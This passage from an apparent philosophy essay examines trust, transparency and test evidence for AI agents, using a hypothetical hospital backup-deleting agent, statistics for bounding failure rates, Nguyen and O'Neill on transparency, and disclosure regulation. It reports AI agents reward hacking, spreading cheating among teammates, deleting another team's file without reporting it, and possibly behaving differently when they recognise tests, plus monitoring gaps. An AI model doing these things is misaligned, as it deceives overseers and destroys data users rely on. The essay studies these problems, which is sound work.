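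Computational reliabilism therefore requires more than a good score. Durán's main example is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used about 1,850 identity photographs, and the network scored 0.95 on a measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that it had not simply memorised the photographs. Durán still thinks nobody is justified in believing its classifications. What counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, and no accepted theory connects it to the distance between a person's eyes. The network may have detected some other difference between the two sets of photographs.

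This seems right, but it makes keeping justification entirely outside the algorithm harder. An obvious way to investigate the network is to find out which features of the photographs it used, and Durán concedes that a supporter of explanatory methods could argue this. The BenevolentAI map raises a similar difficulty, because Durán also uses it to illustrate transparency. Showing that a system incorporates sound science seems to require some knowledge of how the system works, though far less than Humphreys's complete survey. Such evidence is scarce for language-model agents. Nobody wrote a theory of backups into the cloud agent's model, and anything it encodes about backups came from training. Most of the case for the agent's reliability therefore has to come from tests and outside scrutiny.

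The tests must be reliable too. Goldman's theory does not require people to justify their confidence in a reliable process, but Durán and Formanek think researchers should be able to defend the methods they use to judge a simulation. If a simulation depends on a faulty random-number generator, its results are not trustworthy, however carefully the rest was built. Durán and Formanek leave open where this chain of justification ends.

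### How many tests are enough

If reliability is what matters, the hospital needs to know how much a clean record proves. Suppose that an agent has the same unknown probability *p* of failing on each trial, and that the trials are independent. The probability that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, testers look for the value of *p* at which a record this clean would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

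(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a system completes 3,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. Lowering that bound to 1 in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure. If testers see one failure, they need roughly 4,700 trials in total to support the claim of 1 in 1,000.

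Ten thousand correct deletions give an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on the agent's failure rate, and the true rate could be zero. But if the agent deletes a thousand volumes a day, the same record is consistent with a wrong deletion every three or four days. That may be acceptable for old log files, but a hospital might want a bound of 1 in a million for the only copies of patients' records.

Three million trials would be out of the question for a drug, but perhaps not for software. If each trial took an hour, ten thousand copies of the agent could finish them in under two weeks. The expense may be worthwhile for a product that thousands of hospitals will use.

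The rule counts failures but ignores their severity. The two cost-cutting agents differ on files that are expensive to store and not missed until an audit. Suppose such a file comes up once in 50,000 deletions. Ten thousand representative trials would have about an 82% chance of including no such file, and the two agents would then have identical records. This is consistent with the rule, since 1 in 50,000 is well below the bound, but the rare failure may also be the most damaging one.

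The calculation also depends on two assumptions. One is that the trials are independent, meaning that a failure in one does not make a failure in another more likely. This is doubtful when agents work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94% of the time after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Suppose a seller reports 3,000 clean runs by 30 teams of 100 agents, and that in each team either nearly everyone cheats or nobody does. The seller then has only about 30 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is close to 1 in 10.

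The other assumption is that the system will be used in conditions like those of the tests. Running an agent three million times on the same ten practice accounts would show how it handles those accounts, but little about how it would perform in a hospital. Durán gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. It succeeded in the United States, but when hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried it, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to the judgement of local doctors. He concludes that a system may be reliable only locally. For an agent, the relevant conditions also include its version. When the seller replaces the underlying model, the count of test runs strictly returns to zero unless someone can show that the new version behaves like the old one.

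### What a measured record looks like

Current agents still fail often enough for testers to count the failures. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. It includes a measure of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks by satisfying the check on their work without doing the work as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. Each of the 20 models covered has a cheating rate, which is the share of runs in which the model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

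*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports cheating rates ranging from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs, and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. In one scenario, which closely resembles the case of the cloud agent, an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

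These results support London's position in one respect. The highest cheating rate is nearly eighty times the lowest, and a buyer can use that difference to choose between the models without knowing how they work. Better explanations would be a strange reason to choose the agent that cheats in most of its runs.

The figures are much less useful as a guarantee. Even the lowest cheating rate is about 1 in 125, well above the 1 in 1,000 that a hospital could establish with 3,000 clean runs. That rate is also an average across scenarios. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8%, but a customer whose work resembled that one scenario would see far more cheating than other customers. Faisal reports that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times. By the exact version of the formula above, five clean runs of one variant are compatible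 with a cheating rate of up to 45% on it. The averages are uncertain too, with an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5.

Testers also have to notice the failures. In its Frontier AI Trends Report, UK AISI used a language model to look for cheating in the records of its evaluations. Staff refined this monitor several times and checked it against examples they had found by hand, but it could still miss cases, so UK AISI treats the cheating rates it found as lower bounds. If a monitor detects a fraction *s* of failures, *n* runs with no detected failures give an upper bound of about 3/(*sn*) on the failure rate. If the monitor detects half of failures, 3,000 such runs support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 1 in 500.

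One remedy is to build tests in which cheating is easy to recognise. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, planted opportunities to cheat in a set of programming tasks, so that software could automatically detect when an agent took one. This avoids relying on human inspectors or AI judges, both of which make mistakes, but it detects only the kinds of cheating that somebody thought to make possible. Durán and Formanek ask for a way to justify confidence in the test as well as in the system, and this method is a good example.

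### What accuracy leaves out

In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Joshua Hatherley, Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard use London's phrase against him, arguing that preferring a highly accurate black box to a less accurate but more interpretable system can itself be a "lethal prejudice". Patients benefit from a diagnosis only through what they and their doctors do with it, so a system's accuracy doesn't help them if doctors don't use the system or misunderstand its output. Doctors may also prefer systems they can interpret. That preference would already give designers a reason to build such systems, and Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard think it may be justified.

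They are right that a system can be accurate without improving patients' health. But London partly answers them by calling for prospective trials that compare a system with existing care and measure outcomes that matter to patients. If doctors misread an opaque system's results, their patients should do worse in such a trial. So researchers can test whether explanations help people judge better, and the answer may vary by task.

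Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, build this answer into computational reliabilism. For predictions a person makes with an AI system's help, they assess how reliable the two are together under a fixed procedure. A patient would then be justified in accepting a diagnosis if the doctor and the AI system reached it through a reliable process. This answers much of the objection in the clinic. The cloud agent, however, deletes files at night with no doctor or engineer to interpret its output, so the loss depends directly on what the agent does.

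For such an agent, the comparison with drug trials has a more serious weakness. Patients and doctors know they are in a trial, and their expectations can affect the results, so researchers often hide from both who is receiving the drug and who is receiving a placebo. They need no such precaution for the drug itself, because it has the same chemistry whether or not anyone is recording the results.

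An agent, by contrast, takes in a description of its surroundings, and a practice account may differ in many small ways from a hospital's real one. Some models can recognise a test. If an agent behaves differently when it recognises one, its clean runs show only how it behaves in tests, and 3/*n* bounds only its failure rate in tests. More trials of the same kind would tighten that bound, but the hospital would learn little about what happens to its backups. The assumption that use resembles the tests then fails, and this is hard to correct because the difference that matters is whatever the agent itself can detect.

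### Audits and stress tests

A reliabilist's best reply is that a score on a fixed set of tests was never supposed to be the only evidence. Durán's account allows for many kinds of indicator, none sufficient for every system. Ferrario and colleagues explicitly include stress tests, audits of systematic errors, incident reports, monitoring after release and rules for managing updates. All of these can provide evidence about an agent without anyone following its internal calculations.

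A stress test uses cases chosen to provoke failures. The hospital's engineers could create some volumes that are expensive to store and that no program has opened for years, but that the hospital must keep for a future audit. A handful of runs on these volumes might reveal a difference between the two cost-cutting agents that ten thousand ordinary deletions had not. The 3/*n* rule would no longer apply, because the engineers chose the cases deliberately. If an agent deletes the volumes, the engineers have found a serious fault. If it keeps them, how much they have learned depends on how well they guessed where it would fail and on whether it could tell that the volumes were planted as a test.

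Monitoring after release avoids some of that difficulty because it uses real work. The hospital could let the agent mark files for deletion while the storage system kept them for another ninety days. Each decision would then test the agent, and staff could reverse the mistakes they found. They would probably notice ordinary mistakes in that time, but they would not notice a wrongly marked billing record that nobody looks for until next year, unless an auditor checked a random sample of the marked files within the ninety days.

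An auditor might also read the agent's chain of thought or examine its activations. A reliabilist has no reason to refuse this evidence if it helps to predict failures. Reliabilists and defenders of the transparency view would therefore both let the hospital examine how the agent reaches its decisions, but reliabilists think the hospital can do without this when its other evidence is strong enough. That seems right for an agent that sorts old log files. If the agent can delete the only copies of patients' records, the answer depends on whether tests and supervised work can show what it will do when it believes nobody is watching.

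## The view that transparency works against trust

Some philosophers think observation can do harm. People who want agents to be transparent and people who would settle for a good test record both treat it as harmless, though they disagree about how much they need to see. The philosophers make two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The conceptual claim is that trusting someone means leaving them unsupervised, so a person who monitors everything has replaced trust with something else. The causal claim is that people who know they are being watched act differently, and often worse.

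### Trust as not checking

In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, a set of excerpts from her BBC Reith Lectures, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) makes the conceptual claim that anyone who has a guarantee or a proof has no need to trust. The mathematician with the proof-checking program is in that position.

Nguyen develops this thought into a theory in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*. On this theory, to trust something to do a job is to have an attitude of not questioning whether it will. The attitude has two layers: a disposition to accept that the thing will do its job, and a disposition to turn aside doubts about that acceptance. Someone who trusts in this way can still be moved by strong evidence, but tends to dismiss small doubts.

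Nguyen's main example is a climbing rope. A novice halfway up a wall relies on the rope completely and may have excellent evidence that it will hold, but she keeps worrying about it. In one training method, novices jump off repeatedly until falling bores them. They still rely on the rope as much as before, but they no longer think about it and can concentrate on the climb. The reverse can also happen. After another driver swerved across a road and hit Nguyen's car head-on, Nguyen depended on other drivers as much as ever and thought no worse of their intentions, but could not stop checking them.

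Since people can take this attitude towards ropes, phones and the ground, the theory applies to an AI agent whether or not the agent has a will. Nguyen presents this attitude as one form of trust, alongside those that involve good will or commitment. On this theory, an engineer who reads every command before the cloud agent runs it does not trust the agent, however good the commands are. She also loses most of the benefit of having an agent, because she still has to think about storage volumes herself.

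One objection is that she could look first and stop looking later, and Nguyen agrees. A climber can decide to trust a rope because it has held many times, and once she trusts it, she stops asking whether it will hold. People can even keep asking general questions about what they trust. A psychologist who studies the failures of human memory still trusts her own memory if she doesn't question what she remembers having for breakfast. Similarly, the company could pay for a yearly audit of its agent without checking the nightly deletions.

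The conceptual claim therefore counts against constant checking by the person who is supposed to trust, but not against transparency in general, and certainly not against gathering the evidence that would make trust warranted. Nguyen calls people gullible if they build new technology into their lives too readily, and warns that a service such as Google Search can change without its users noticing. An agent can change in the same way when its seller updates it, so the company would have to check it again from time to time.

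People also cannot monitor everything. O'Neill lists those whom societies appoint to prevent abuses of trust, such as auditors, examiners and the police, and asks whether each of them is trustworthy. Every guarantee is incomplete, so at some point people have to trust. If the engineer installs software to watch the agent, she will eventually stop questioning the software.

Even where monitoring replaces trust, that may be no loss. If the hospital could get a real guarantee that its backups were safe, its managers would have little reason to miss trusting the agent. A critic of monitoring therefore has to show that it does some damage, which is the subject of the causal claim.

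### How an audience changes what people say

In *Trust and Transparency*, the fourth of the lectures, O'Neill argues that transparency can add to the ways people deceive the public. For example, a head teacher writing a reference for a pupil can mention that the pupil is often late if only the employer will read it. If anyone may read it, candour could bring her a complaint, so she writes something pleasant and empty. Employers learn less from her references and, once they realise why, have less reason to trust them. O'Neill expects people who know that everything they write will become public to "massage the truth". The argument assumes only that honesty is riskier for the teacher when others can read what she writes, not that she is especially good or skilled.

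O'Neill's examples from British public services are less direct evidence. Schools had a reason to choose the exam boards with the easiest papers, and hospitals could shorten their waiting lists by concentrating on certain procedures. But the government backed these targets with funding and rankings, so the damage may have come from the penalties rather than from openness itself. She also observes that reports of mistrust grew in the same years that audits and targets multiplied. Her own lectures give a reason to discount this, since she argues that polls are a poor guide to whom people trust. People who claim to distrust hospital consultants still want their operations.

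### How an audience changes what experts do

On O'Neill's argument, experts under scrutiny go on making the same decisions and invent reasons for public use. Nguyen thinks the decisions themselves can get worse, and calls this the epistemic intrusion argument:

1. Transparency towards the public requires experts to justify their actions to non-experts.
2. Non-experts cannot grasp many of the experts' real reasons.
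3. Experts therefore come under pressure to offer reasons that non-experts can grasp.
4. That pressure distorts what experts say and what they do.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise. Some reasons take training to assess even when an expert writes them out in full, such as the reasons for choosing one climate model over another. Others are hard to put into words. An experienced paediatrician can tell at a glance that a baby is seriously ill from its colour, its movements and the way it meets her eye, but she might struggle to justify that judgement on a form.

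Nguyen's best-known example is Charity Navigator, which rates charities for donors. For much of its existence it relied mainly on overhead, the portion of donations that a charity spends on its own staff, offices and administration. Overhead does not measure how much good a charity's work does, though low overhead sounds like efficiency and Nguyen used the ratings for years. A charity that can't afford specialists or decent pay eventually does its work badly. Donors followed the ratings, so even charities that reported honestly competed to cut costs after the cuts had begun to hurt their work.

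How far the distortion goes depends on how closely outsiders can check. Members of Congress once criticised the National Endowment for the Arts because plays it had supported sold few tickets. Ticket sales are a matter of record, so the Endowment could not invent a better story. It could have limited itself to plays likely to sell reasonably well, then picked the best of them by its own standards. It would be worse if its staff started choosing plays *because* they would sell, since their knowledge of theatre would then hardly matter. Nguyen cites research that found something similar at American law schools, where administrators at first weighed a magazine's rankings against their other values, but within a decade most had made the rankings their main goal.

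What outsiders ask to see also matters. Doctors judged by how many patients survive are free to choose the treatment, but having to justify each prescription takes that freedom away. By this reasoning, a hospital that asks only for an agent's record of results intrudes less than one that asks for its reasons. However, asking for results is safe only where laypeople can recognise success, as they can when a bridge stays up. Nguyen thinks oversight by fellow experts does less harm because they are less likely to misunderstand what they see, although the public then has to trust the overseers.

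A related argument concerns shared experience rather than expertise. Some reasons are fully available only to members of a community, so a demand to justify everything to outsiders pushes members to hide those reasons or stop acting on them. Nguyen describes a university that set up a support programme for LGBTQ+ students and staffed it largely from that community, because such staff would understand what the students were going through. The staff wanted to reserve spaces for those students. The administrators who oversaw the programme could follow the staff's reasoning but gave it little weight, and saw the plan as discriminatory.

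Nguyen calls such considerations intimate reasons and admits that many philosophers would reject them because they hold that reasons are essentially public. Outsiders can also disagree with a community they understand. The administrators in the example may have appreciated the students' need and still thought that a rule against excluding people mattered more.

### The case for suspicion

Nguyen still does not reject transparency. Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and legal reformer, wanted officials to work in constant public view because he thought power corrupts. In framing laws, he wrote, "suspicion cannot possibly be carried to too high a pitch". Nguyen accepts this as a good reason to watch political leaders. Intuitive judgement can also conceal prejudice. Philosophy departments that hired whoever struck them as "good at philosophy" went on hiring mostly white men, and it took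 simple counts to expose the pattern.

Outsiders often cannot tell skill from corruption. When an arts administrator gives a grant to an unknown artist, someone who doesn't know the field cannot tell whether the administrator has spotted a talent or is helping a friend. Nguyen therefore concludes that we need both trust and transparency, that the two are in tension, and that people can only choose which losses to accept in each case. Surveillance makes most sense where the people being watched are likely to be corrupt and the overseers are careful, and it does most damage where skilled, well-meaning people answer to careless or ignorant overseers. For most work, Nguyen would prefer occasional inspections to permanent surveillance.

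One of Nguyen's own cases is COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Its developers had to decide, for instance, whether to use data on people's social and economic position, which makes predictions more accurate but can lead to longer sentences for the poor. Machine learning experts have no special knowledge of what is fair, so opening that choice to outsiders interferes little with their expertise and could bring in expertise they lack.

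### An experiment on control

Economists have tested a related idea, that people behave worse when someone shows distrust in them. *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006) describes an experiment in which one player, the worker, has 120 units of money and decides how many to pass to another player, the employer. The employer receives two units for each unit passed. Before the worker chooses, the employer can either leave the choice free or impose a minimum transfer, which was 5, 10 or 20 units depending on the version of the game.

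A purely selfish worker passes the employer nothing when free to choose and exactly the minimum when the employer sets one, so an employer who expects selfishness should always set one. Yet most workers passed less when the employer set a minimum. Most of those who reacted badly said they took it as a sign of distrust. An earlier draft, *Distrust* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2004), reports that most employers left the choice free and received more on average than those who set a minimum.

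The effect on employers' earnings did not simply rise or fall with the size of the minimum. Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose that half the workers are selfish, and that the other half would pass 36 units if trusted but only 16 if controlled, or the minimum if that is higher. The average transfer is then:

| Minimum | Selfish workers pass | Generous workers pass | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
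| None | 0 | 36 | 18 |
| 5 | 5 | 16 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 16 | 13 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

A weak control offends generous workers and gets little out of selfish ones, while a strong control gets enough from everybody to make up for the offence. If more of the workers were selfish, even a weak control would be worth imposing.

Later results are mixed. *Hidden Costs of Control: Three Repetitions and an Extension* reports three repetitions of the versions with the two lower minimums, using 364 subjects. The results largely conflicted with the original ones, and the hidden costs were mostly small. Other experimenters have reproduced the effect, though in one experiment it disappeared when the minimum applied to both players. Some people seem to resent distrust, but how strongly they react varies a good deal with who is playing and how the control comes about.

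The experiment is also about control more than observation. The employer learns what the worker passed with or without a minimum, but the minimum takes away some of the worker's freedom. The experiment therefore supports the idea that signs of distrust can weaken good will, but it provides little evidence about what happens when people merely publish information.

### Which effects carry over to AI agents

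Resentment is the effect least likely to carry over to AI agents. It requires a worker who would have been generous and who takes offence, and nobody has to assume that an AI agent would do either. A model trained on human writing might imitate a slighted employee, but its developer can test for this by running it on the same tasks with and without a notice that someone is watching. Counting lost good will as a harm in advance also assumes that the agent has good will, and the hospital wants to look because it does not know what the agent is aiming at. Until it has some evidence of good will, it has no reason to protect it, and Bentham's presumption seems the better starting point for an agent that can delete every backup.

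The pressure to give acceptable reasons is a more serious concern, because it can affect even a model that has no feelings. Developers train models partly by having people or other models rate their answers, then adjusting the model to make highly rated answers more likely. If raters prefer explanations that sound careful and familiar, training will favour such explanations whether or not they describe what produced the answer. The result resembles the empty reference a head teacher writes to avoid a complaint, even if the model has no fear of complaints and no intention to deceive. Developers can create the same pressure on the chain of thought if they reward or penalise what it contains.

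But AI developers, unlike schools, can read a model's reasons without rewarding those that look good, because reading them doesn't change the model unless the developer uses them in training. The teacher starts writing differently as soon as she learns that she has an audience. However, a developer that tries several versions of a model and keeps the one with the most reassuring reasons applies the same pressure that training would. A model may also write differently if it can tell from its instructions that someone will read its reasoning.

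The concern about epistemic intrusion applies to an AI agent only to the extent that the agent has expertise to protect. Suppose the company lets its cloud agent delete a volume only for a reason that the finance director can understand, such as "nobody has opened this for a year". The agent may have picked up subtler signs that a file still matters, but it couldn't use them under this rule, and the billing records needed for next year's audit would qualify for deletion. London similarly objects to giving up accurate diagnoses for simpler models. Requiring understandable reasons does little harm if an agent only sorts old log files, but it could do much more if the agent reads scans better than any doctor.

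The first premise of Nguyen's argument does not always hold for machines. A paediatrician cannot hand over a recording of how she recognised an ill baby, so her overseers have to ask her to explain herself. Engineers can record a model's activations without asking it to justify anything, and the model can keep using whatever subtle signs it has found. However, the engineers may not be able to understand the recording.

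Intimate reasons depend on a shared life. There is no good evidence that agents have one, but their users do. If the LGBTQ+ support programme used an agent to answer students' messages, the agent's complete logs would contain what the students had confided, and publishing those logs to make the agent transparent would expose the students.

The causal claim applies fully to the people who build and sell agents, because they have reputations and expertise to protect. An engineer who knows that customers will read her incident report has the same reason as the head teacher to write a bland one. Public rankings of how often agents cheat could also develop the same problem as Charity Navigator's overhead ratings. They help buyers now, but they give every seller a reason to train its agent on situations like those in the ranking. An agent could then cheat less in those situations and as much as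 ever elsewhere, so a hospital would learn less from the agent's low score.

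## The view that trust belongs to people and institutions, not to AI

The people who build and sell an AI agent have reputations and promises to keep, and the agent does not. Some philosophers conclude that a hospital that uses the agent can trust only the seller. They think the hospital can rely on the agent, as it relies on a lift, but that it is a mistake to call this trust.

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, defends this position against the European Commission's expert group on AI, which wanted every part of an AI system, including the technology itself, to be trustworthy. He sets out three accounts of trust, all of which involve confidence that someone will do something, a belief that they are competent to do it, and vulnerability if they don't. The accounts differ over motive. On the rational account, motive is irrelevant, and trusting someone means predicting them well. On the affective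 account, which Baier and Jones hold, the trusted person acts from good will and is moved by the thought that someone is counting on them. On the normative account, they do what they ought to do, and others can fairly blame them if they fail.

Ryan accepts that AI can meet the three shared conditions. But he thinks that nothing matters to a program, so it cannot be moved by a hospital counting on it. He also thinks that nobody can sensibly hold it responsible. That leaves the rational account, which he thinks describes reliance rather than trust. He borrows an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter, in which a sexist employer treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The women can predict his conduct, so the rational account implies that they can trust him. Ryan takes this as a reason to reject the account.

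Ryan's worry is partly practical. If a self-driving car crashes because of a fault in its decision-making, a manufacturer that sold it as a trustworthy agent could try to blame the car. Ryan wants the blame to stay with the manufacturer and would replace the phrase "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI". *Ethics of AI in Medicine* similarly describes talk of trusting an AI tool as a metaphor for trusting the people who design or use it.

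### Agents that choose among aims

Ryan wrote about narrow AI, systems built for limited tasks, and set general AI aside as speculative. His argument depends on this restriction more than it first appears. He says artificial agents act on criteria their designers set. He uses the philosopher Herman Tavani's story of a robot chauffeur that refuses to run a red light on the way to hospital. Tavani felt let down but thought it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal, since its software left it no alternative.

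That excuse doesn't fit the cloud agent well, because its owner let it decide what to cut. It could have shrunk a server, asked the engineer, or deleted the volume, and on another run it might have done something else. On accounts of trust that require only vulnerability to another's choices, the agent can be an object of trust. On Hawley's account it would also have to make commitments, and it is unclear whether replying "I won't delete the only copy" counts as making one.

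Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp drop the requirement of good will. As *Beyond the algorithm* explains, they define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations, which good will can strengthen. On their account, an AI system's obligations come from its functions. Some functions come from its designers' intentions, and others from a history of successful performance. If the cloud agent's designers meant it to save money without losing records, and it has a history of doing so, it is trustworthy to the extent that it is strongly disposed to keep doing so.

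One difficulty is that designers can intend bad things. If a company builds a travel assistant to recommend whichever airline pays the company a kickback, the assistant fulfils its design function every time it misleads a customer. The account therefore needs some limit on which designs create obligations.

Ryan's point about responsibility is stronger than his point about motive, because an AI agent cannot compensate anyone for lost records. Even so, people can trust someone who does not bear full responsibility. Parents may trust a ten-year-old to feed a neighbour's cat and still expect to pay for a vase the child knocks over.

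The hospital doesn't need to settle this, because even if it merely relies on the agent, it still has to find out whether the agent will leave the backups intact, and the problems with test records are the same as before. Ryan's view adds a second thing to investigate, the seller.

### Trusting strangers and companies

The kickback example comes from the security technologist Bruce Schneier, whose *AI and Trust* (2025) distinguishes interpersonal trust, which people have in friends, from social trust, which lets them deal with strangers. Interpersonal trust rests on morals and reputation, while social trust rests mainly on laws and security technologies. A person can ask a friend to take a parcel across town or pay the post office to do it, but only the second can grow into a worldwide delivery service. Driving a taxi used to be one of America's most dangerous jobs. Uber's drivers and passengers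 still don't know one another, but the company tracks both and lets each rate the other, so both have reason to behave.

Schneier thinks that people confuse the two kinds of trust when they treat companies as friends, and that AI will make the confusion worse. An assistant that talks fluently, notices its user's moods and helps with private matters will seem like a friend. But it may be a "double agent" that serves the user while also secretly serving the company that controls it. He therefore wants governments to regulate the people and companies behind AI, including by requiring them to disclose how they train their systems, limiting manipulation, setting security standards, and imposing penalties large enough to change behaviour. He also wants universities, nonprofits and governments to build public models as a counterweight to corporate ones.

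Schneier and Ryan agree about machines but view companies differently. Ryan accepts that eBay's customers may trust eBay to honour its commitments to them. Schneier calls corporations "precisely as immoral as they can get away with". Such a company resembles Potter's employer, and by Ryan's standard its customers rely on it rather than trust it.

The two views call for different evidence when a hospital is choosing a seller. If the hospital is relying on the seller's commitment, it should look for times when the seller kept a promise even though doing so hurt its own interests. If it is relying on the seller's fear of the law, it needs to know whether a regulator would find out about a breach. Schneier says enforcement requires the ability to recognise violations, so his kind of trust depends heavily on disclosure.

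### Handlers and dogs

In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) puts responsibility on people who work more closely with the machine. He is writing mainly about soldiers, and proposes that anyone who works with an opaque, autonomous system should act as its handler, much as a soldier handles an assault dog. The handler cannot see why the dog acts as it does, but is familiar enough with it to have a feel for when it is likely to misbehave. Wood points out that owners often trust a pet more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows far more about why animals behave as they do.

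Under the proposal, handlers would work with a system throughout its life. During training, they would learn what data it trains on and what mistakes it makes, and try to trick or break it. They would go with it into the field and decide when it is safe to "take off the leash", which would make them answerable for what follows. Afterwards they would help the technicians find faults and have a say in any retraining.

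Wood denies that trust requires transparency. He draws on the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who found that when people call someone trustworthy they may mean capable, reliable, sincere or ethical. Tests in many conditions could show that an opaque targeting system is capable and reliable. If it always held back when civilians were near, people might even call it ethical. But while Wood thinks a dog can be sincere with its handler, he finds it unclear how an AI system could be.

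He also lists ways the comparison fails. One AI system can run many weapons at once, so a single fault may appear in all of them. Its errors come from bad data, programming mistakes or sabotage rather than fear. Attachment to a machine can also defeat the purpose of using one, as when a bomb-disposal soldier ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to rescue a robot.

Familiarity also has the same weakness as a test record, because it comes from watching behaviour. A dog's handler knows fear and excitement at first hand, and the dog will be the same animal tomorrow, whereas an update can change an agent. Explanations could make up for some of this. Wood accepts that they may help a handler who is already familiar with a system, though they may also give false confidence.

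A more basic difficulty for the hospital's engineer is that she was not there when the seller trained the agent. Wood says nobody can simply buy an AI system and expect to use it with full effectiveness and responsibility. If he is right, most customers cannot be proper handlers unless the developer tells them about the training they missed.

### What developers disclose

On average, developers disclose less than half of what researchers have asked of them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, such as whether a company describes its training data. The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024 but above the 37 of the first edition in 2023. Part of the fall may reflect changes in the index, since the researchers added indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. IBM scored 95,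 while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies revealed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and how people use their models after release.

A high score shows that a company is forthcoming, but not that its agents are safe. A company could outscore a maker of better agents by disclosing more. The index is still useful for judging the company, because customers can't compare a developer's conduct with its promises if the developer publishes neither.

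California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, makes some disclosure compulsory. Its main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations and earn over $500 million a year. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessment and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. They may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security, but must describe the redactions and keep the unredacted text for five years.

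SB 53 is aimed at catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than a billion dollars of damage. The cloud agent's seller therefore would not have to report the loss of one company's billing records.

The European Union's AI Act covers more developers, but most of the information it requires goes to officials and business customers. Since August 2025, companies that release new general-purpose models in the EU have had to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to firms that build on the models, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026, and companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply. In Nguyen's terms,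 much of this is expert-aimed transparency. The hospital benefits if the officials do their job, which it would have to take partly on trust.

The US federal government has relied on voluntary commitments, which AI companies made by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls, which an audit might apply, are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

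### Reviewers who see more than the public

Developers have reasons to withhold some information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors and that some is commercially sensitive. Instead of publishing this information, Anthropic shows it to outside experts and lets them publish their conclusions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has done the most prominent reviews of this kind.

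Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, deals partly with misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that undetected severe and pervasive misalignment was very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from the misalignment it knew about. One limitation it listed was that models might recognise tests more often than it believed. A blogger's reading of the 186-page document, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), notes that the company had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

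In their October review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave as their best guess that Anthropic had reached the right conclusion and that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July. They attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to the safeguards or to Anthropic's efforts to train the models well. Reassurance based on limited capabilities weakens as models become more capable.

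The reviewers were harsher about the evidence, calling the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. This second criticism is close to the test for good evidence that follows from Jacovi and colleagues' work. If Anthropic would probably have reported a low risk either way, its report gives the hospital little reason for confidence, even if the risk really is low.

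They had worked from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples that the company withheld from the public. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the published report would have overestimated the monitoring, and nothing in the text could have corrected the error. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since describing gaps in monitoring could help someone exploit them, but the effect on the public's judgement is the same whatever the reason.

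METR did this review under fairly restrictive terms. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal report, so they were judging Anthropic's account of its evidence more than the evidence itself. Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the review or veto its publication, but did neither. The reviewers made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments, and none affected their conclusions. A reviewer who knows the company holds a veto may still write more gently, as O'Neill's head teacher does, though this review shows little sign of it.

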